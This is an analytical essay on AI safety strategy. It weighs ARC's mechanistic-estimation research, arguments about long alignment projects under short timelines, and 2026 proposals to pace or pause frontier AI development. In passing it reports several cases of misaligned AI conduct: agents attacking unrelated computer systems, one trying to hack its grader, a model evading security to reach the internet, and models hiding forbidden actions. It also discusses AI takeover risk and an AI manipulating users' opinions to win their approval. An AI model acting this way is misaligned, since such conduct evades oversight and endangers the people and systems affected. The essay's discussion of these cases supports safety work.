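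ARC's method did especially well on rare events. In one test, the computing budget allowed about 5,700 samples. With that many, sampling is less accurate than guessing a probability of zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700. ARC's method kept its typical relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that. The relative error of sampling is roughly 1/√(*Np*) for *N* samples and an event of probability *p*, so sampling would need about six million samples, or 1,100 times as many, to match ARC's method.

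A trained network is a much harder case, because training has selected its weights for a purpose, so they no longer behave as if they were random. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

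Winer writes that ARC's researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and turning it into advice. They have spent very little time on real-world data. As far as he knows, no one at ARC can spell out how to detect that a model is producing good results for the wrong reasons. Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. One of the test models he hopes to explain has only 432 weights, while the largest AI models have trillions. The results so far are therefore good evidence that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling, but hardly any evidence that ARC can explain a language model. A 10% chance of full success within a few years seems optimistic unless AI does much of the research.

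But if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is wrong, it may find out fairly soon. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that it reorganised its research around outperforming random sampling partly because this goal was more concrete than its earlier ones. Christiano now sees a significant probability that, if the plan is going to fail, ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

A long research project is a better bet than its length suggests if failure would often show early. Suppose a five-year project has a 10% chance of success, and a failure would have a 50% chance of showing within the first year. There is then a 45% chance that the staff can move to other work after one year. If the year passes without such a failure, the chance of success rises to about 18% (0.10/0.55).

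### Why late work can't replace early work

Steven Byrnes, in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* (2023), uses "endgame safety" to mean safety work done in the last moments before powerful AGI, or even after it is running. Some of this work, such as checking the AGI's source code for bugs, can't happen earlier. But Byrnes objects to the claim that people should save their effort for the endgame because they will know more by then.

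They will also be more rushed, since a less careful company may release its own AGI if they wait. Byrnes agrees with Soares that extra people can't speed up conceptual research much, and hiring quickly usually means accepting people with less relevant knowledge. If safety depends on new tools, someone has to design, build and debug them. Even after researchers find a good idea, others may take years to accept it. Byrnes compares this to evolution and plate tectonics, which seem to have won general acceptance partly because older scientists who rejected them died.

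Understanding a failure doesn't guarantee that researchers can fix it. They might reproduce deception in an early AGI system, then train the system to deceive them better while trying to remove the deception. Or they might find that the whole design is wrong and have no time to start again.

Byrnes wrote before AI agents could do much research, and these agents weaken part of this argument. A company can now run thousands of copies of its best agent, so adding more doesn't lower their quality, and agents can build some tools much faster than people. But people still need time to understand an unfamiliar idea and decide whether to rely on it. Research done now also trains the people who will later have to make those decisions.

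In 2023, Byrnes didn't think the endgame had begun, but he wanted some people to plan for the possibility that it had. He concluded that people should do the safety work that is possible now and also prepare for the work that has to come late.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that starting a research programme can be worthwhile even if people have no hope of finishing it. He points out that someone will have to decide what the first AIs that do research will study. If people have already partly developed a line of research, they can tell AI to continue it. Otherwise they will have to rely more on AI's judgement about which questions matter.

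Nesov applies this mainly to decision theory and agent foundations, which study what it means for any agent to have goals and make good choices. People might need decades to turn such theories into practical alignment methods. His argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving late, because the unfinished theory is supposed to be useful as soon as AI can develop it. In the earlier comparison of projects, this would give the slow project some value even if AGI arrives in 2027.

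The argument fails if nobody assigns AI to the work. One commenter on Nesov's post thought AI companies would ignore research their leaders didn't respect, so researchers should concentrate on making their ideas credible. Another replied that outsiders could use publicly available models. But a company that builds a very capable AI researcher may keep it for internal use, or keep most of the computing power for its own projects, which would leave outsiders at a disadvantage.

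An unfinished theory could also be wrong, and a commenter warned that giving AI a flawed research programme might entrench bad ideas. The commenter also suspected that theorists favour Nesov's argument because it justifies what they already do. That suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to people who work on current models too. Giving AI several competing approaches, along with the known objections to each, can reduce the risk of entrenchment.

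Planning for a handover should change how researchers work. They can leave the parts that need a lot of engineering until agents make those easier, and concentrate on the hardest conceptual step and on ways to check later results. An exact problem, some failed attempts and a test that a solution must pass would help an AI researcher much more than a vague essay about a promising theory.

### Urgent problems and scarce researchers

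Two AI companies' interpretability teams, which study what happens inside models, have moved away from slow research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that developers would have to solve on the way to AGI. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now puts more effort into research that could help immediately or within six to eighteen months.

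Lindsey gives strong reasons to work on immediate problems. Anthropic needs to know why its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. It also needs new ways to monitor models as their written reasoning becomes less informative. An interpretability researcher who pursued a ten-year theory instead of working on these problems could leave a serious fault in models that people already use.

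Christiano thinks existing methods could work in principle in 70 to 80% of cases, but that an AI takeover could still happen in those cases if companies apply the methods badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC, and thinks technical people should by default try to prevent such failures.

He replies that a little work on a neglected approach can still be worth more than additional work on a popular one. Ambitious research becomes more neglected when company teams leave it. Whether it is worth starting also depends on who would do it. According to Winer, ARC can divide much of its work on estimators among academics from different fields, each working on a type of computation they already understand. A physicist who extends a method to a new kind of network probably wouldn't otherwise be investigating incidents at Anthropic. For someone who would be, the urgent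 work is usually the better choice.

### Whether AI will redo the work

Even if a project finishes in time, AI might soon be able to repeat it in a few days. When Anthropic had AI agents work on common alignment faults, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger. A researcher who spends three years on a similar method could easily end up saving AI only a week of work.

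Foundational research is harder to automate in this way because it often starts without an agreed measure of success. But ARC's work on estimators now has one, because anyone can compare an estimate's error and the compute it uses with those of sampling. So AI could take over much of this work quite soon, which ARC wants. Its researchers already use AI extensively, and it is hiring someone to automate more of the research.

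The work that made the problem measurable is most likely to keep its value. ARC spent years on vaguer ideas about explanation before it settled on the goal of competing with sampling. A future AI might have found the same goal, but people would have had to judge whether it was the right one without much experience of the alternatives.

The objection that the research may finish too late is harder to answer. If the AI Futures Project is right and a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, ARC's staff may have only about a year before AI can do their jobs. Christiano's 10% estimate already includes the chance of running out of time, but people who expect AGI sooner than he does should lower it. For them, most of the value of a project like ARC's would come from what it could hand over by the end of 2027.

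### What to study if language models stall

If language models stop improving before they can automate research, AGI might still arrive within a few years through a new design, or it might take decades. Work tied to today's models would lose some of its value, but other research would become more valuable because it could influence what developers build next.

Byrnes points out that early safety findings can affect early design decisions, but once one approach is close to AGI, a safer rival may never catch up. A stall would give researchers another chance to influence which approach is developed. They could compare how easily people can oversee each leading candidate. In a system built around LeCun's world models, for instance, overseers might be able to inspect the outcomes the system predicts before it acts. That would help only if they could understand the compressed descriptions it uses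 to make those predictions.

Continual learning would need particular attention. ARC's plan relies on watching a model's structure form during training, so if a system never stopped learning, researchers would have to watch it for as long as anyone used it. Developers would also need to know how much a system could change before its old safety tests stopped being valid. Researchers can begin on both problems with small systems that already learn during use.

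Some questions matter for any design. ARC's central conjecture is that, for any type of network, there is a mechanistic method at least as good as sampling. A method for one type won't necessarily work for another, since ARC has so far learned something new from each new type. Agent foundations research might carry over more easily because it doesn't start from a particular design, but for the same reason it could reveal little about the system people eventually build.

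More time would also help researchers work out what AI should be aligned to, which Winer calls the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. He favours AI that follows a user's current preferences on most matters and defers to the user's later judgement on hard questions. But an AI trained to win that later approval could change the user's opinions instead of improving anything. Distinguishing real improvement from changed opinions is a technical problem for any capable AI, whether or not it is a language model.

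Language models would still be useful after a stall. Researchers could study the same models for years, without starting again every few months, and could learn which safety methods keep working over long periods of use. If those models were too limited to be dangerous, people could also use them fairly safely to help research whatever came next. Funding might be the main practical difficulty, since a stall would probably make investors and governments less interested in AGI just when long projects had become more worthwhile.

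## Whether to seek more time before doing more research

Most long alignment projects started now would finish after 2027. Some people who expect AI to automate its own research by then conclude that delaying AI matters more than starting another project. Campaigners have asked for a pause since at least 2023, but in 2026 the companies building AI began to ask for something similar. In June, The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted developers to set up a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down or temporarily stop if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage the risks.

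### Amodei's plan for pacing

According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026), Amodei thought in January 2026 that slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. By September he had changed his mind, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable.

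Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

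Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
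- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The essay sets no target speed, but Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, which allows a rough estimate of the slowdown required. If a milestone is *T* months away at the present pace, delaying it by *G* months requires slowing progress to *T*/(*T* + *G*) of that pace. For a milestone twelve months away, gaining one year means halving the pace, and gaining two means cutting it to a third. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, so halving its pace would return it to roughly its speed before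 October 2025. If progress would otherwise have kept accelerating, gaining a year would require a larger slowdown.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) turns the plan into an outline for a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block internal training as well as public releases. The law would also require embedded evaluators and bar models above certain levels of ability unless their safety and security had improved to match. The newest idea is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

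### Voluntary slowdowns and a full pause

*An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, in a September essay for OpenAI, said he expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. In July, he had signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. On the day his essay came out, OpenAI reported that its research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day they worked themselves, so the company was not slowing down yet.

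The AI Futures Project wants to stop AI research and development as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that a pause would give more time and show China that the United States was serious. The two countries would then negotiate an agreement to slow down together. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing to China.

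The pause comes first partly because of the group's own forecasts. In July, the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. Four months later, it expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, an agreement in 2029 would come too late unless something else had slowed AI down first.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how to set the limits. Amodei would base them on a model's capability and safety, while the AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Nobody can yet measure a model's risk reliably, so officials deciding whether a model was safe enough would face constant disputes. Computing power is easier to measure, although a cap would slow a careful company as much as a reckless one.

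### Whether political will is the scarce input

Some advocates argue that AI safety now lacks political will more than it lacks research. They say that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but that companies also neglect well-known precautions. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest overall score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59%. By this measure, companies could improve a great deal without new ideas, though they would still be far from full marks.

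Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tried to estimate how much political will reduces the risk of an AI takeover by judging that risk at several levels of effort. He put it at about 45% under "Plan D", which is roughly today's situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to get safety measures adopted. He put it at about 7% under "Plan A", in which governments enforce a strong international agreement that slows development. Part of the reduction comes directly from governments and companies taking the danger seriously, and part from having time to apply technical safety work. These figures were tentative judgements rather than the output of a model, and Greenblatt has since revised them and now expects a smaller reduction.

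On the original figures, raising the chance of Plan A instead of Plan D by one percentage point would lower the overall risk by 0.38 points. Paul Christiano estimated that ARC's work over the following few years would lower it by 0.4 points. The two estimates start from different levels of risk, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that advocacy could reduce risk about as much as a good research project by raising the odds of an agreement only slightly. If Plan A reduces risk by only half as much as the original figures imply, advocates would have to raise the odds by about two points to match the research.

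It is unclear whether any group can shift them by even one point. By mid-2026, about 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. At that rate it would reach half of Congress in about fifteen months, around autumn 2027. But discussing a danger in public is a much smaller step than voting to slow an industry down. Some people also think early action could do harm. The policy writer Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but worries that hasty rules would lock in a bad system of regulation.

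The low risk that Greenblatt estimates under Plan A depends on people using the extra time well. If nobody did the technical work, an agreement would postpone the danger without removing much of it. The estimates therefore don't show that researchers should all become advocates. They make a better case for funding advocacy than for moving an interpretability specialist into it.

### Whether delay helps alignment

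A slowdown makes AI safer only if alignment research advances faster than AI capabilities in the meantime. It might not, because researchers have often made progress on alignment by studying stronger models, as they did with chain-of-thought monitoring. If alignment depends on stronger models, a pause would stall alignment along with capabilities, and developers would face the same problem when it ended.

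Amodei accepts this argument for the models of 2023. Those models could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or cheating, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thinks today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

The second claim is easy to believe. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, so researchers would not run out of things to study in current models during a two-year pause.

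Two years may still not be enough if alignment requires a long chain of new concepts, however many experiments people can run. Lifland doesn't think anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and he expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small and says little about needing many years. A short delay would therefore satisfy him more than the AI Futures Project, which could still value the time to negotiate a longer one.

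The form of the delay matters too. If governments banned new training runs, alignment researchers would have to work with existing models, which would eventually hold them back. A waiting period before a company could use a new model to build a better one would largely avoid this, because the company could still use the model for safety and security work immediately. Alignment researchers would get two or three months with their company's strongest model before anyone used it to build a stronger one.

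### China and other rivals

A company that slows down alone can delay AGI only by as much as its lead. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival and delays for six, the rival reaches AGI first, three months later than the leader would have. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest jump in its Gemini models the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay.

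Support for a joint slowdown is broader than it was. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, records that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay within a day. Two days earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, had publicly opposed slowing down. But agreeing with an essay is easy, and those who agreed didn't have to accept a specific limit.

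The same arithmetic applies to countries. Parekh reports that, in the second essay, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If so, a slowdown by the United States alone could gain a year at most, the bottom of the range Amodei hopes for. Gaining two years would require China to slow down as well, or to fall further behind. Amodei's figures therefore support Lifland's complaint that the second essay relies too little on an international agreement.

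Amodei sees the Chinese threat as a reason to reject a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which could widen the US lead and allow a longer slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

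Racing may not protect the lead. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the weights. In that case, the company would have given up its safety margin for a lead that lasted only until the theft. Better security could therefore do more than another few months of progress to make a slowdown possible.

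### Rules that companies could follow alone

Critics also ask why companies need a law before they do what they say is necessary. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who writes about technology and politics, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for restraint, and that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks obey supervisors who are backed by the government's power to punish.

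Amodei's second essay proposes a law that would partly meet this last objection by giving the government power to block dangerous models. Until such a law passes, evaluators depend on the goodwill of the company they are evaluating. Anthropic, for example, decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see.

Anthropic wants a law that requires a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company is trying only 14 days on its own. Competition explains some of the difference. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals waited none could lose most of a lead of a few months without slowing the rest of the industry. That is a fair argument against 90 days, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic can't wait longer than 14. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day it announced its delays, so investors, at least,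 were not alarmed.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is to Amodei's defence of Anthropic's place at the front of the race. Amodei argues that a careful leader can pull other companies towards better practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate for superintelligence, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies the faster progress.

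### What companies and governments have done

OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits that would change over time on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces an earlier reply in which Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators.

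Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. It says no incident prompted this. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. Pausing releases may prevent some harm, but it doesn't slow research inside the company, and it makes Anthropic's progress harder for outsiders to follow.

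Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time the waiting periods would gain. The figures are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland generously assumed that the longer waiting period would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
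| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

A wait can gain more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. But it doesn't stop research, since the company keeps using its previous model and loses only the extra help the new one would have given. If AI's help sets the pace of progress, a short wait of *w* days delays a milestone by roughly

*w* × ln *k*,

where *k* is the factor by which progress speeds up before the milestone. With a 14-day wait, a 2.7-fold speed-up gives a delay of 14 days and a 7.4-fold speed-up gives 28, close to Lifland's figures. If progress didn't speed up at all, the wait would gain nothing. The policy therefore costs a company little if fears of runaway self-improvement are wrong, and slows it most if they are right.

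Delaying one training run gains far less time. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The gain is small because research continues during the delay, so the run should start with better methods.

Six weeks can still matter a great deal for alignment work on that model. A change to the pretraining data that would have missed a November start might be ready by January, even though AGI is hardly any further away. Anthropic's staff transfers may help more. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior capabilities leaders. If 100 people stay for a year, they add 100 person-years of safety work, much of it taken from the teams that make models more capable.

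The US government's main step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and that Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators don't limit how fast a company can train a model or use it to do research, so they don't directly gain any time. They could make a later limit easier to enforce, because they would already know the company's systems and could check whether it was complying. The hotline that the United States and China agreed to set up for reporting AI incidents could also help, by giving the two governments some practice at cooperating before they try to negotiate a slowdown.

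The next Congress would have to enact any legal waiting period. Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh notes, but even a quick law might take most of 2027 to pass and take effect. If the AI Futures Project is right, much of the speed-up before the first Superhuman AI Researcher would already have happened by then, so a waiting period would do little to delay that system's arrival.
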